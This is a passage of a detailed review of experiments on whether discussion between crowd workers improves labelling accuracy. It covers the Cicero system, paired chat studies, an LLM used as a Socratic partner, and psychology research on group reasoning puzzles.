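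In the early MicroTalk pilot, nearly as many workers abandoned correct answers as adopted them. If about half of the pilot's workers had started out correct, *a* and *b* would have been almost equal, and re-matching similar workers would have achieved little. Cicero's entry test, named rules and training in argument could all plausibly raise *a* relative to *b*.

The model overestimates the chance of reaching agreement, because Cicero does not let a pair discuss the same question twice. Suppose *a* is 0.3, *b* is 0.1, and one of five workers is correct. That worker has a 13% chance (0.6⁴) of talking to all four of the others without anyone changing their mind. The process then stops, with the wrong answer still ahead four to one. Since other stalemates can occur later, the true chance that everyone ends up correct is below 67%.

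The model also assumes that people who have just changed their minds are as persuasive as anyone else. This is plausible if a rule convinced them, since they can quote it to the next person. One worker in the Codenames experiment similarly told a partner that they too had chosen "window" until somebody explained the case for "bridge". But a worker who gave in because their partner sounded confident has no such argument to repeat.

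*Obstacles to the spread of unintuitive beliefs* (2019) describes an experiment in which participants saw that an earlier participant was reliable at a perceptual task, and most of them accepted that person's surprising answer. When they had to convince somebody else, only a minority mentioned the earlier participant. Some appealed to what they could see, although looking had originally led them to a different answer. People who change their minds out of deference may therefore fail to persuade the next person.

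Learning and dropout could push the results either way. A worker who learns a rule in one discussion can use it on later questions, which would raise *a* over time, but workers can also learn a mistaken reading of a rule and spread it. If the only correct worker leaves the lobby before persuading anyone, their vote still counts, but nobody is left to argue for it.

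## Cicero: what the experiments measured

Cicero raises accuracy only if workers with correct answers win more arguments than they lose. Chen and colleagues tested this on LivedIn and the Codenames word game, and on both tasks workers' answers became much more accurate after discussion. The experiments show less clearly whether discussion beats voting, or how much of the gain came from letting workers reply to each other.

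### LivedIn: discussion against one-shot argument

The LivedIn experiment used 23 hard questions, 20 from MicroTalk and 3 from the data of Liu and colleagues. To avoid long waits before the first discussions, the researchers split the questions into batches of 7, 8 and 8. A separate group of workers discussed each batch, with 9, 16 and 13 workers respectively. Another 12 workers worked through all 23 questions in a rebuilt version of MicroTalk's one-shot workflow.

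Average accuracy rose by 16.7 percentage points in the discussion groups and by 6.8 points in the one-shot group, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.0143). Workers in the discussion groups had seven or eight questions each, so their gain amounts to about 1.3 more correct answers per worker, compared with about 1.6 for one-shot workers, who had 23 questions.

| | Discussion | One-shot argument |
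|---|---|---|
| Workers | 38, in three groups | 12 |
| Questions per worker | 7 or 8 | 23 |
| Gain in average accuracy | 16.7 points | 6.8 points |
| Chats or counter-arguments per worker | 7.7 | 16.8 |
| Average time for each | 225 seconds | 14 seconds |
| Pay for each | $0.50 | $0.05 |
| Written justifications | For every question | Only when no other worker had given the same answer |

Chats took so much longer largely because workers waited for their partners to respond. They also cost more. The groups held 147 chats, and both workers in each chat earned 50 cents. Including the ten cents each worker received for a first answer and its justification, discussion cost about $7.70 per question, excluding training. The one-shot workflow cost about $1.10. For $7.70, a requester could buy more than 150 separate votes at five cents each.

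One-shot argument also cost less per corrected answer. Chats cost about $3 in pay for each net change from wrong to right, while stored counter-arguments cost about 54 cents. A requester who wants a modest improvement would do better with the stored arguments. Discussion is worth its price only if it corrects answers that would stay wrong no matter how many workers read the stored arguments.

### Codenames: nearly every answer right

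In the Codenames experiment, 12 workers answered seven questions and then discussed their disagreements. For each question, they had to find the one word that fit a positive clue without fitting a negative one.

Average accuracy rose from 66.7% to 98.8%. Twelve workers each answered seven questions, so about 56 of the 84 answers were right before discussion and 83 afterwards. The chats averaged 124 seconds, shorter than on LivedIn, and each worker took part in about six.

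At least 20 of the 23 LivedIn questions had the answer True, so discussion could have raised accuracy there just by making workers more willing to say True. The Codenames result avoids this problem because the right word changes from question to question. The gain must have come from workers moving towards the right word, not from a general leaning towards one answer.

The task was well suited to argument, though. Chen and colleagues wrote the questions to have one best answer, and checked with expert testers that there was a convincing rebuttal to every wrong word. Anyone who knew what the words meant could find that rebuttal and explain it in a sentence. The bonus for finishing with the right answer also gave workers a reason to give up an answer they no longer believed. Many labelling jobs have neither a decisive argument against each mistake nor an answer key to base such a bonus on.

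The experiment had no comparison group. Chen and colleagues considered one-shot argument impractical with so many options, but they could have asked some workers just to recheck their answers. A worker who learns that somebody else chose "bridge" may recheck the clues and see the connection before the partner has explained anything. Some of the 32-point gain could come from this rechecking.

The statistical test gives a p-value far below one in a billion, but this overstates the evidence because the workers' answers are not independent. If one worker explains "bridge" to a second, who explains it to a third, three correct answers come from one insight. Tang, Ho and Yin (2019), in *Leveraging peer communication to enhance crowdsourcing*, treat this higher correlation between answers as a drawback of discussion, alongside the extra pay. The gain on these seven questions is too large to be due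 to chance, but seven questions are a small sample for predicting accuracy on others.

### What workers wrote in the chats

The transcripts show whether workers used the chance to reply. LivedIn chats averaged 7.5 messages (median five), not counting the two prepared justifications that opened each chat. Codenames chats averaged 8.3 messages (median seven). Some of the extra messages in Codenames were about words that neither worker had originally picked.

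Chen and colleagues read all 185 transcripts and labelled four kinds of move:

- **Refuting:** giving a reason why the partner's answer is wrong.
- **Querying:** asking the partner to explain or clarify, as in "How would bridge work?"
- **Countering:** answering the partner's explanation with an objection. When one worker wrote that Erdogan's government was affiliated with Turkey, the other replied that the sentence might describe one of Turkey's allies.
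- **Using a previous discussion:** repeating reasoning learned from an earlier partner.

The table shows how often each appeared in chats that ended on the correct answer.

| | LivedIn | Codenames |
|---|---|---|
| Refuting | 42% | 59% |
| Querying | 25% | 35% |
| Countering | 34% | 14% |
| Using a previous discussion | 16% | 10% |

Querying and countering most clearly need a live partner, since a stored argument can already refute the opposite answer to a yes-or-no question. Between 34% and 59% of the successful LivedIn chats contained at least one of these two moves, depending on how often both appeared in the same chat. So at least two-fifths of the successful chats contained neither, and in those a good stored argument might have worked as well.

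Some workers carried an argument from one partner to the next (last row), which supports the idea that a minority answer can spread through people who have just adopted it. The figures count only workers who mentioned the earlier chat, so the real share is probably higher.

These percentages cannot show that any of the moves helped, because they describe only the chats that ended well, and workers may have refuted each other just as often in chats that ended badly. Chen and colleagues tested the link for only one habit, citing the named LivedIn rules. Workers who referred to a rule used its short name in 70% of all chats and 75% of those that reached the right answer, but citing the names had no significant correlation with how a chat ended. The names may have saved time without making the correct side more persuasive.

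Longer chats were more likely to end in the right answer on Codenames but not on LivedIn, where discussion was compared with one-shot argument. The missing correlation on LivedIn is only weak evidence against the idea that extra turns made discussion work. An easy misunderstanding can be resolved in two messages while a stubborn one takes fifteen, which would hide any benefit of the additional messages.

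The transcripts also gave clues about why people changed their answers:

| Reason for changing | LivedIn | Codenames |
|---|---|---|
| An argument convinced them | 79% | 55% |
| They agreed on what something in the question meant | 3% | 28% |
| They learned something about the task or its rules | 18% | 17% |

It makes sense that meanings mattered more in a word game. But the figures are not proof that workers rarely gave in for social reasons. A worker who wants to end an awkward chat can write "good point" without being convinced, and a reader of the transcript would have trouble telling the difference.

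### Little sign of later learning

Many workers in the pilots told Chen and colleagues that discussion had helped them understand the task. To check, the researchers gave workers new questions to answer alone at the end. On four LivedIn questions, accuracy was 66.7% among workers who had not argued, 69.3% after one-shot argument and 73.9% after discussion. On one Codenames question, it was 46.7% without discussion and 52.0% with it. Accuracy was higher with argument in each case, but none of the differences is statistically significant, and tests this small could easily miss a real improvement of a few points.

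Still, workers whose answers to the Codenames questions were almost perfect after discussion were right only about half the time on a new question. Discussion had given them the answers to particular questions and, at most, a little skill at the game. A requester would therefore have to pay for discussion on each new hard question.

A larger experiment had a similar result. In *Working in Pairs*, Ho and Yin (2018) had Mechanical Turk workers tell Siberian huskies from malamutes, read number plates or transcribe short recordings. Workers who had discussed two items with a partner were no more accurate on the next items, which they did alone, than workers who had not yet discussed anything. In a follow-up on nutrition questions, workers improved on later questions only when they also received expert feedback and the new questions involved related concepts. Ho and Yin attribute that improvement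 to the feedback.

### How discussion compares with majority vote

Chen and colleagues did not directly compare discussion with a vote among the same workers. The gains of 16.7 and 32.1 points are increases in the average worker's accuracy after discussion, and a vote can be much more accurate than the average voter.

In the Codenames experiment, a simple vote could give different results at the same average accuracy. If eight of the twelve workers chose the right word on every question, average accuracy would be 66.7% and the vote would get all seven questions right, so discussion would waste money. If all twelve were right on four questions and only two or three were right on each of the others, the average would be the same, but the vote could fail on those three questions, and discussion would be valuable.

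In their conclusion, Chen and colleagues say that both of Cicero's results are much higher than anything achievable without argument. Their evidence is the 65% ceiling that Drapeau and colleagues found for voting and EM. That figure comes from LivedIn, so it doesn't support their claim about Codenames.

Even for LivedIn, where the questions were nearly the same, the comparison is loose because Cicero's workers had more training and passed a stricter entry test. In the learning test, workers who had not argued scored 66.7% individually on similar questions, slightly above the old ceiling for a vote. A vote among these workers might be more accurate still, or it might be no more accurate because they share the same misunderstandings. Every worker in the discussion groups had answered alone first, so counting those first answers as votes would have given a direct comparison without collecting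 more data.

The other aggregate result compares Cicero with one-shot argument. Chen and colleagues simulated MicroTalk's one-shot workflow at larger budgets, running 100 simulations at each budget and combining the answers by majority vote or EM. The simulated accuracy levelled off, and Cicero's combined answers were 5 percentage points more accurate. The published paper describes this advantage as accounting for cost, because spending more on one-shot argument would not have closed the gap in the simulation. This doesn't establish that Cicero was the cheaper way to reach any given accuracy.

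The five-point margin is small. Each question in this set is worth 4.3 points, so Cicero got about one more question right. The margin also comes from a single set of chats, and with different workers it might have disappeared or doubled. The simulation had only 12 one-shot workers to draw on. Reusing them can't show what a new person with a better argument would have added, so the levelling-off may partly reflect the small sample.

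Ho and Yin compared discussion with voting, which the Cicero study did not do. When their workers labelled dog pictures alone, the majority's error rate levelled off at about 20% as votes were added. When workers first discussed each image with a partner, the majority was wrong on only about 10%. Both methods used the same number of workers per image. Discussion took much longer, but paying for more solo votes would not have matched its accuracy on this task, because the solo error rate had already stopped falling.

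### What else differed between the conditions

The LivedIn result shows that one set of procedures did better than another. Chen and colleagues present multi-turn, contextual argument as the important difference, but they changed several other things at the same time.

Workers in the discussion groups had more chances to change their minds than one-shot workers. They averaged about one chat per question, with several on some questions because of re-matching. One-shot workers read about 0.7 counter-arguments per question and never more than one. Each chat corrected a net 0.17 answers per participant, compared with 0.09 for each stored argument. Chats were therefore nearly twice as effective, a narrower gap than the one between the headline gains of 16.7 and 6.8 points.

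Attention could explain some of the remaining difference. Workers who had eight questions and earned 50 cents per chat had more reason to think hard about each question than workers who had 23 questions and earned five cents per counter-argument. The latter spent an average of 14 seconds on each counter-argument, which is enough time to read a short argument but hardly enough to recheck the rules. One-shot argument might have done better with shorter batches, higher pay and a minimum reading time.

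The discussion groups also wrote a justification for every answer. This probably did not give Cicero a head start, although asking for reasons was associated with a seven-point difference in first answers in the MicroTalk experiment. First answers in Cicero's two conditions did not differ significantly in any batch, and Cicero's gain counts only improvement after them. But writing reasons may have affected the chats, since workers who had already put their case into words could have argued it better or become more reluctant to drop it.

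The workers may also have differed between conditions. Chen and colleagues do not report assigning them at random. In the discussion condition, 64% of recruits passed the entry test, compared with 43% in the one-shot condition, a gap that chance could produce with so few people. Similar first answers suggest similar skill, but a comparison between 12 people and groups of 9 to 16 would miss moderate differences. It also doesn't measure how willing workers were to listen to a partner.

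The p-value of 0.0143 has the same problem as the Codenames test. The calculation treats workers as independent, but those in the discussion groups had been changing each other's answers. With only three such groups, one unusually persuasive person could have raised a whole group's average, and the true uncertainty is larger than the p-value implies.

Live contact is another difference. People may try harder because they expect to meet a partner, or they may agree with a partner to be polite. Ho and Yin gave every worker four solo items and two discussion items and randomized which came first without telling workers the order, so different kinds of people were unlikely to choose or abandon the two versions. Workers who knew they had a partner spent longer on the dog pictures before the chat, 21 seconds against 16, but their first answers were significantly better only in the transcription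 task. After the chat, answers improved significantly in all three tasks.

Expecting a partner therefore explains only a small part of their gain, most of which came during the chat. But a chat also reveals the partner's answer, and Ho and Yin had no condition in which workers saw that answer but could not talk. Someone else's reading of a blurred number plate may be useful even without an explanation.

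To isolate the effect of replies, an experiment could keep Cicero's matching, pay, time and batch size, but limit half of the pairs to one message each. If the pairs with full chats still did better, replies would explain the advantage. Replies probably helped, especially on Codenames, where a worker could argue against the word their partner had chosen. The experiments don't show how much of the ten-point difference between the LivedIn conditions came from replies.

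### When Chen and colleagues think discussion is worth its cost

Chen and colleagues would reserve discussion for the hardest work, such as building difficult test sets, where a wrong label makes a correct system look mistaken, and making high-stakes decisions, where people will want an explanation as well as an answer. For training data, it may be better to skip even majority vote and collect a larger number of noisy labels, since machine-learning systems can often tolerate some errors.

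Chen and colleagues changed their claims about cost slightly between versions. In the preprint, they wrote that Cicero was more accurate than any other approach "regardless of cost". In the published paper, they limited this claim to a comparison with simulated one-shot argument, but still called multi-turn argument the best option for anyone who needs the highest possible accuracy.

The Cicero paper expects the cost to fall if workers do not have to be online together. Workers could reply when notified, and nobody would be paid to wait. With a much larger set of questions, live chats would also involve less waiting, because a free partner would usually be available. Neither version has been tested, and workers might give slower exchanges less attention than they give a live partner.

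Requesters can also save money by choosing the questions more carefully. Tang and colleagues treat this as a budgeting problem in which the requester decides at each point whether another discussion is worth its price. Their method gave requesters more value than the simpler policies they compared it with.

Chen later tried sending only some items to discussion, using the system that separates disagreement from ambiguity. Workers rated how similar pairs of words were and how toxic online comments were. Among the tenth of items with the most disagreement, guidelines written after discussion reduced disagreement by 22% for the word pairs and 11% for the comments. Applying the same remedy to every item worked less well, because when one kind of uncertainty fell, the other rose. The ratings had no answer key, so the experiment measured only whether workers agreed more closely, and they could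 have agreed on a worse rating.

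## Other experiments in which workers discuss their answers

A worker who chats with a partner learns the partner's answer and the reasons for it. Either could have led people to change their answers in Cicero and in the paired chats that Ho and Yin studied. *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement* (Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues, 2018) separated the two effects by showing some workers the other answers without letting them talk.

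### Seeing who disagrees, with and without a chat

In their main experiment, 316 Mechanical Turk workers went through four short stages that began an hour apart. In the first stage, workers labelled ten texts alone. Some were Amazon product reviews that might be sarcastic. Others were sentences from the MicroTalk study that might imply that a person had lived or died in a particular place.

The system then formed groups of three in which one member disagreed with the other two. In the second stage, every member had to post at least one comment on each disputed text. In the third, they read each other's comments, posted at least one more and privately gave a final answer, which could be one of the two labels or "irresolvable". In the last stage, the system revealed the final answers and asked workers why their group had or had not agreed.

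Two smaller sets of workers reconsidered their answers without a chat. One set of 24 did only that, while the other set of 26 first saw who agreed and disagreed with them. Schaekermann and colleagues compared all the workers' F1 scores on relation sentences with known answers. F1 combines a worker's precision with recall, the share of the true relations that the worker found. Workers who had talked scored significantly higher than those who had only reconsidered (p < 0.001) and those who had also seen the disagreement (p < 0.05). Their scores were also higher than those for workers' first answers (p < 0.01). The two sets without a chat did not detectably improve on first answers.

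This is better evidence than Cicero's that some of the improvement comes from conversation itself, since learning about a disagreement did not measurably help on its own. But the published statistics imply only 119 scores across all four conditions, so a gain of a few points from seeing the disagreement could easily have gone undetected.

The size of the improvement is harder to establish, because the paper charts F1 scores but doesn't report accuracy for each condition. *Wisdom of the Crowd, Without the Crowd* (Khadar, Runningen and colleagues, 2025) later used the researchers' released data to calculate accuracy on 21 of the relation sentences. Workers who finished the experiment were right 47.2% of the time at first and 48.9% at the end. Cicero's workers gained 16.7 points on similar sentences.

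The 1.7-point gain understates the effect of discussion because it includes answers that workers never discussed. Even so, fewer than 8% of all relation answers switched from one label to the other, possibly because workers had too little training. They saw the definition of the relation beside each sentence but did not have to pass an entry test like Cicero's, so many may not have known the rules well enough to recognise a good argument.

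Dropouts were also a problem. About 78% of workers completed all four stages, and Schaekermann and colleagues discarded 110 of 418 groups because too few members were active or the dissenter had left. Workers who finished earned $6 for about an hour's work. The researchers also offered each member 50 cents for every disputed text on which the whole group chose the expert answer. This bonus gave confident workers a reason to persuade the others, but a worker who held out alone could not earn it.

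### Disagreements that discussion did not settle

The researchers checked how often everyone ended up on the majority's side in 136 of the groups with two workers against one. They report that this was about as common as all other outcomes together (p = 0.44). They give no percentage, but their test statistic implies a split of 73 to 63, without showing which was more common.

Schaekermann and colleagues take this as a sign that their procedure discouraged groupthink (blind agreement with the majority). That reading is generous, because the other outcomes include groups that never agreed as well as groups in which the dissenter persuaded the other two workers. If the majority prevails half the time and the dissenter merely holds out the rest of the time, the procedure doesn't help a requester who hopes that a correct minority will spread its answer.

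The study is more informative about which disputes stayed unresolved. After the discussion, workers picked possible sources of the disagreement from a list. The researchers fitted a logistic regression, a model of how each factor changes the odds that everyone in a group agrees on a label. The table converts their published coefficients into the probability of agreement for a group that would otherwise have had a 50% chance of agreeing.

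| Factor | Chance of agreement |
|---|---|
| Every member called the case subjective, compared with none | 10% |
| Every member blamed contradictory evidence, compared with none | 19% |
| Every member blamed a fuzzy definition, compared with none | 19% |
| All members wrote equally much, compared with one writing almost nothing | 18% |
| Two against one, compared with one against one | 34% |

The first three rows partly reflect hindsight. Workers chose their explanations after the chat, and people who have just failed to agree may well decide that the question was a matter of taste.

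It is more surprising that groups with more equal shares of talk were less likely to agree, since people usually think of balanced discussion as good discussion. When these groups did agree, they were also less likely to choose the correct label. A simple explanation for the lower rate of agreement is that easy disputes end quickly. One person explains the rule, the other writes "oh, I see", and the first person has written most of the words. When both keep writing, neither has found an argument that persuades the other. A requester who forced quiet workers to say more would probably not get more agreement.

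Workers initially disagreed more often about sarcasm than about the relation task. The researchers measured this disagreement by entropy, which is 0 when everyone gives the same answer and 1 when they split evenly. It averaged 0.85 for sarcasm, the value for a split of about 72 to 28, and 0.61 for relations, the value for about 85 to 15. Even so, groups were slightly more likely to reach agreement on the sarcasm cases, though the difference was not significant. Because sarcasm has no official definition, their agreement does not show that they found the right answer.

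Workers could not reliably predict which questions would be contentious, so asking them in advance may not save a requester much money. On the relation task, they predicted disagreement with 61% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. On sarcasm, they did no better than guessing. Workers expected most other people to disagree with them in fewer than 1% of cases, so those in a minority seldom know it.

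### Disagreement and ambiguity

Workers can choose the "irresolvable" option to report that discussion will not help, but by then the requester has already paid for it. Chen later collected range ratings, which are meant to identify such cases before discussion. The dissertation uses "ambiguity" for uncertainty within one person's judgement and "disagreement" for uncertainty that appears only when several people's judgements are compared.

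A yes-or-no label does not show how sure a worker is. Two workers who lean slightly towards opposite answers give the same pair of labels as two who are certain of those answers. Ranges distinguish these cases. In Goldilocks, Chen's tool for collecting ranges, the worker sees a scale that already holds some rated items, such as online comments ordered from harmless to toxic. To place a new comment, the worker moves a lower marker up from the bottom until it reaches a comment that is more toxic than the new one, or that the worker cannot tell apart from it. The worker moves an upper marker down from the top in the same way. The gap between the markers shows how unsure the worker is.

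Suppose the scale runs from 0 to 1. If two workers both mark the range 0.2 to 0.8, they agree that the comment could fall almost anywhere on the scale, perhaps because it replies to a message they cannot see. Neither can supply the missing context, so a discussion between them would achieve little, but showing them the earlier message might help a lot. If one marks 0.1 to 0.2 and the other 0.8 to 0.9, both are confident and are probably using different standards, which they could usefully discuss.

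In Chen's workflow, such a discussion ends in new written guidelines, which can settle a whole class of cases. In the experiment by Schaekermann and colleagues, groups could point out that a definition was vague but could not replace it, so the next group met the same problem. This helps explain why fuzzy definitions obstructed agreement there. On LivedIn, which already had detailed official guidelines, workers could often settle a dispute just by quoting a rule.

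### Free chat in pairs

All these experiments involved judgements about text. Ho and Yin wanted to know whether discussion would help with other common kinds of crowd work, including tasks where workers do not choose an answer from a list. They borrowed the procedure from peer instruction, a teaching method in which university students answer a question, argue about it with their neighbours and then answer again before the instructor explains it.

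Their system paired workers as they arrived, whether or not their answers would conflict. Both partners first answered alone. They then saw each other's answers, had two minutes to chat freely, and submitted new answers, which could still differ. Workers earned a flat 60 cents for six items, plus 10 cents for each correct final answer.

In the study, 388 workers told huskies from malamutes, 382 read number plates from photographs and 250 transcribed five-second recordings. For the plates and recordings, Ho and Yin counted the character changes needed to correct the worker's text and divided this by the length of the correct text. Final answers after discussion contained significantly fewer errors than solo answers on all three tasks (p = 0.005 for number plates and below 0.001 for the other two). The paper shows average error rates only in charts, and the only gain it quantifies is a halving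 of the majority vote's error rate on the dog pictures.

In the chats about plates and recordings, workers often seem to be pooling evidence more than arguing. One worker told a partner that the speaker in a recording "pronounces 'was' with a v-sound", which explained a word the partner had found puzzling. Two people who each catch a different half of a sentence can produce a transcript that neither could have written alone.

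Majority vote is also less useful on such tasks. If five people submit five slightly different transcripts, none has a majority, which is why Ho and Yin tried voting only on the dog pictures. Unlike voting, discussion lets workers combine partly correct answers.

The gains did not carry over to later solo work, except on nutrition questions when an expert's explanation followed the chat. To test whether the chat had contributed to that improvement, Ho and Yin ran another experiment with 494 workers, in which everyone got the expert's explanation but only some had discussed the questions. On later questions, those who had talked were wrong 27.3% of the time, compared with 22.7% for those who had worked alone. The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.093), but it gives no support to the idea that workers learn from discussion.

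One possible reason, based on the chat logs, is that pairs answered the question in front of them without drawing a general lesson. A pair would work out that a meal with peanut butter contained more protein than one with banana, but not that nuts are rich in protein. Knowing how peanut butter compared with banana was little use when the next question compared peanut butter with cream cheese. Workers also discussed only two items, for two minutes each, while students in courses taught by peer instruction hold such discussions for months. Repeated discussion might teach crowd workers more, but a requester would have to keep them for much longer.

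### Partners with different skills or political views

Ho and Yin found gains when they paired workers by order of arrival. Pairing workers who know different things might help more, since two people with the same gap in their knowledge cannot correct each other. Duan, Ho and Yin (2020) tested this idea in two experiments in *Does Exposure to Diverse Perspectives Mitigate Biases in Crowdwork?*

For the first, they generated artificial faces in two styles, one with paler skin and dark hair and the other with more tanned skin and light hair. All workers read the same instructions, but half saw training examples that differed mainly in skin colour and half saw examples that differed mainly in hair colour. The workers' later answers confirmed that the two groups had learned to look at different features. After training, the workers had to say which of two sets of faces belonged to a given style.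 116 workers answered alone, 156 discussed each question with a partner who had the same training, and 120 discussed it with a partner who had the other training.

Workers with a differently trained partner were slightly more accurate than those who worked alone, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057). They were no more accurate than workers whose partner had the same training (p = 0.956). Duan and colleagues found no advantage for mixed pairs even on questions where the two sets differed clearly in only one feature. These questions should have strongly favoured mixed pairs, because two workers trained on hair, for example, would both have trouble with a difference in skin.

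In the second experiment, workers decided whether political statements were factual claims or opinions. The statements came from a Pew Research Center survey, which had found that people tend to call a statement factual when it suits their own side. The researchers used a Pew quiz to classify workers as leaning liberal or conservative. They compared 101 workers who answered alone with 68 pairs who shared a political leaning and 47 pairs of one liberal and one conservative. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the three conditions (p = 0.193).

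Duan and colleagues suspect that many workers did not understand what their partner was telling them. The chats lasted at most two minutes and averaged 3.4 messages per question on faces and 2.7 on political statements, compared with 7.5 in Cicero's LivedIn chats. A worker who has learned to look only at hair may need more than three messages to see why skin matters. Workers also never found out which answers were correct, so they could not discover that a partner's strange advice was good.

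These results do not rule out a modest benefit from a well-chosen partner. With so few pairs, and only four questions each on faces, the experiments could have missed a difference of several percentage points. They also varied the partner's background but left to chance whether the two workers' current answers differed. Two workers with opposite politics may agree about a particular statement, and two liberals may disagree. Cicero pairs people only when their answers conflict, which at least avoids paying for conversations between people who already agree. None of these experiments compares that rule with random pairing.

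### A language model as the partner

Finding a human partner at the right moment is expensive, so Khadar and colleagues tried using a language model instead. It asked workers Socratic questions about their labels, seeking their reasons and probing them for gaps. The model was Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model that is now far behind the best. The researchers instructed it to stay impartial, use no outside knowledge and keep its replies to two or three sentences.

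The 133 participants, recruited on the platform Prolific, each labelled one product review for sarcasm and one relation sentence, both taken from the texts Schaekermann and colleagues had used. They then discussed each label with the model, sending it at least two messages, and could change their answer afterwards.

Unlike a peer in a discussion, the model is not supposed to defend an answer, so workers explain their answers to it without facing an opponent. It can therefore question workers who all agree, whom Cicero would never pair. But it cannot pass on an insight from a worker who has seen the right answer.

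On the 21 relation sentences with known answers, accuracy rose from 53.5% to 64.8%, while in the older data on human discussion it rose from 47.2% to 48.9%. The larger gain is based on only 71 labels, of which 38 were correct before the dialogue and 46 after it. Khadar and colleagues report no significance test for this gain. About 24% of labels changed across the whole relation task. If the same share of these 71 labels changed, a net gain of eight would mean roughly twelve corrections and four new mistakes. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time.

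The comparison with human discussion is also loose. It compares people recruited on another platform seven years later with workers who had more texts to label, and it includes human answers that nobody discussed. It has no participants who reconsidered or wrote out their reasons without the model, so it cannot separate the effect of good questions from the effect of explaining an answer. In MicroTalk and in the experiment by McDonnell and colleagues, workers who had to give reasons were more accurate even without a partner to question them.

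All of the net gain came from workers becoming stricter about whether a sentence supported the relation. Where the answer key was no, correct labels rose from 20 to 29 out of 45. Where it was yes, they fell from 18 to 17 out of 26. The model sometimes gave participants the false rule that a sentence had to state the relation explicitly. That rule would improve accuracy on any set where most answers are no, just as a general drift towards yes would have helped in MicroTalk. The majority of no answers is odd, because the sentences came from MicroTalk's data and all twenty of the hard ones used there had the answer True. The answer key is worth checking before building on this result.

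Participants switched about 6% of their sarcasm labels after discussion with the model, compared with 11% in the human discussions, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.066). They nevertheless became much more confident. Across both tasks, the share of labels they felt "very sure" about rose from 58% to 85%, while it stayed at about 66% in the human discussions. The model's most common kind of message approved the participant's label, and one participant remarked that you could "steam roll the AI". This added confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, since more than a third of the relation labels with known answers were still wrong, and a requester who gave extra weight to confident workers could end up with worse labels.

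The dialogue did not clearly save labour. Participants earned $5 for two items and spent about 15 minutes on labelling and discussion, or nearly eight minutes per item. In the experiment by Schaekermann and colleagues, ten texts took about an hour of work, or six minutes each. Khadar and colleagues describe that experiment as taking up to four hours, but this seems to include the gaps between stages, when workers were free to do something else. The dialogue does require less coordination. Nobody has to wait for a partner or come back an hour later, and no group falls apart because its only dissenter has left.

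## Group discussion of reasoning problems in psychology experiments

The labelling experiments show that a worker with the right answer sometimes convinces a mistaken partner, but they do little to explain why. Psychologists have studied this question for decades using logic and arithmetic puzzles with a definite answer that most people get wrong. On many of these puzzles, one person who understands the problem can convince a whole group.

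### The Wason card-selection task

The psychologist Peter Wason devised the best-known of these puzzles in the 1960s. Four cards lie on a table, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides are A, K, 4 and 7. Participants must say which cards they need to turn over to test the rule that any card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other.

Most people choose A and 4, or only A. The correct answer is A and 7, because an odd number behind the A or a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. Nothing behind the 4 could break it, since a vowel would fit the rule and the rule does not cover consonants.

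Someone who sees that the 7 must be turned over can ask the others, "What if there's an A on the back of the 7?" Anyone who understands the rule can work out that an A there would make it false. People who chose the 4 have no equally good reply, because no letter on its back would break the rule.

In *Collaborative Reasoning* (Moshman and Geil, 1998), people discussed the task in small groups. Between 70% and 80% solved it, compared with 10% to 20% of people working alone, as summarized in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups* (Trouche, Sander and Mercier, 2014). Maciejovsky and Budescu (2007) found a smaller difference, 50% against 9%.

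Majority voting could not have produced these results, because if each of five people has a 15% chance of solving the puzzle, a majority of them will be right less than 3% of the time. A group that adopted the correct answer whenever at least one member had it would succeed 56% of the time. Moshman and Geil's groups did better than that, which suggests that some groups worked out the answer together.

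### Arguments or confidence

Psychologists call this pattern "truth wins". Confidence, rather than the arguments, could explain it, because people who have solved a puzzle may also sound surer of themselves. In a 1997 experiment by Zarnoth and Sniezek, pairs worked on easy mathematical problems. All 24 pairs whose more confident member was right adopted that person's answer, but so did seven of the 12 pairs whose more confident member was wrong.

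Trouche and colleagues tried to separate the effect of an argument from the effect of the arguer's confidence by presenting arguments in print. They gave 42 students three short arithmetic puzzles, including one about a bat and a ball that cost $1.10 together, where the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people say the ball costs 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5 cents, because a 10-cent ball would mean a $1.10 bat and a total of $1.20. After answering, each student read a printed argument by an earlier participant, with no sign of how sure that person had been. Students with a wrong answer switched to the right one in 18 of 40 cases. No student switched from right to wrong in 35 cases.

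A larger version gave 215 Mechanical Turk workers a logic puzzle. Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes, because if Linda is married, she is looking at the unmarried Patrick, and if she isn't, the married Paul is looking at her. Most people answer that they can't tell, because they don't know whether Linda is married.

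After reading this argument, 65 of the 166 workers who had given the usual wrong answer switched, and 62 of them could explain why. None of the 19 who had solved the puzzle changed their answer. The workers who had been more confident in the wrong answer were no less likely to switch (42%, against 36% of the less confident half). When the question was changed so that the same argument no longer worked, only one of 26 workers was persuaded by it, so people were responding to the logic and not just to how clever the argument sounded.

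In the face-to-face version, Swiss students answered the puzzle alone and then in groups of three to five. The share giving the right answer rose from 22% to 63%. In all 11 groups where a member had solved the puzzle alone, the group adopted that answer, although in four of them the most confident member was someone else. Three of the other 11 groups found the answer during discussion.

The perfect score leaves out one group, which rejected a correct member's answer because widowers or people in civil unions might be neither "married" nor "not married". Trouche and colleagues excluded the group because they considered this objection defensible. Annotators raise this kind of objection all the time, since real guidelines use words such as "lived" and "visit" whose exact meaning is open to dispute.

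Printed arguments persuaded 39% to 49% of mistaken people, while live groups with a correct member nearly always settled on that member's answer. This supports Chen and colleagues' view that replies help, though the groups had to agree on an answer, so some members may have gone along without being convinced. At least some had understood the argument, since 39% of students could afterwards solve two new puzzles of the same kind alone, compared with 22% on the first puzzle. Crowd workers showed little such learning, perhaps because two labelling questions seldom depend on the same step of reasoning.

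Other research gives confidence a larger role. Aramovich and Larson (2013), in *Strategic demonstration of problem solutions by groups*, point out that few studies have directly observed how correct members explain their answers. Trouche and colleagues report that, in Aramovich and Larson's data, confidence influenced the groups' preferences whether or not the confident person was right. When only one member had the right answer, that person sometimes kept quiet because they weren't sure of it.

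Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers count correct answers. On a multiple-choice question, some people guess right and can't explain why, so they have no argument to offer. Trouche and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if its author could justify it. When a requester collects True-or-False labels, many of the workers who answer correctly will have guessed, so the requester should expect groups to settle on the correct answer less often than these groups did.

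### Demonstrability

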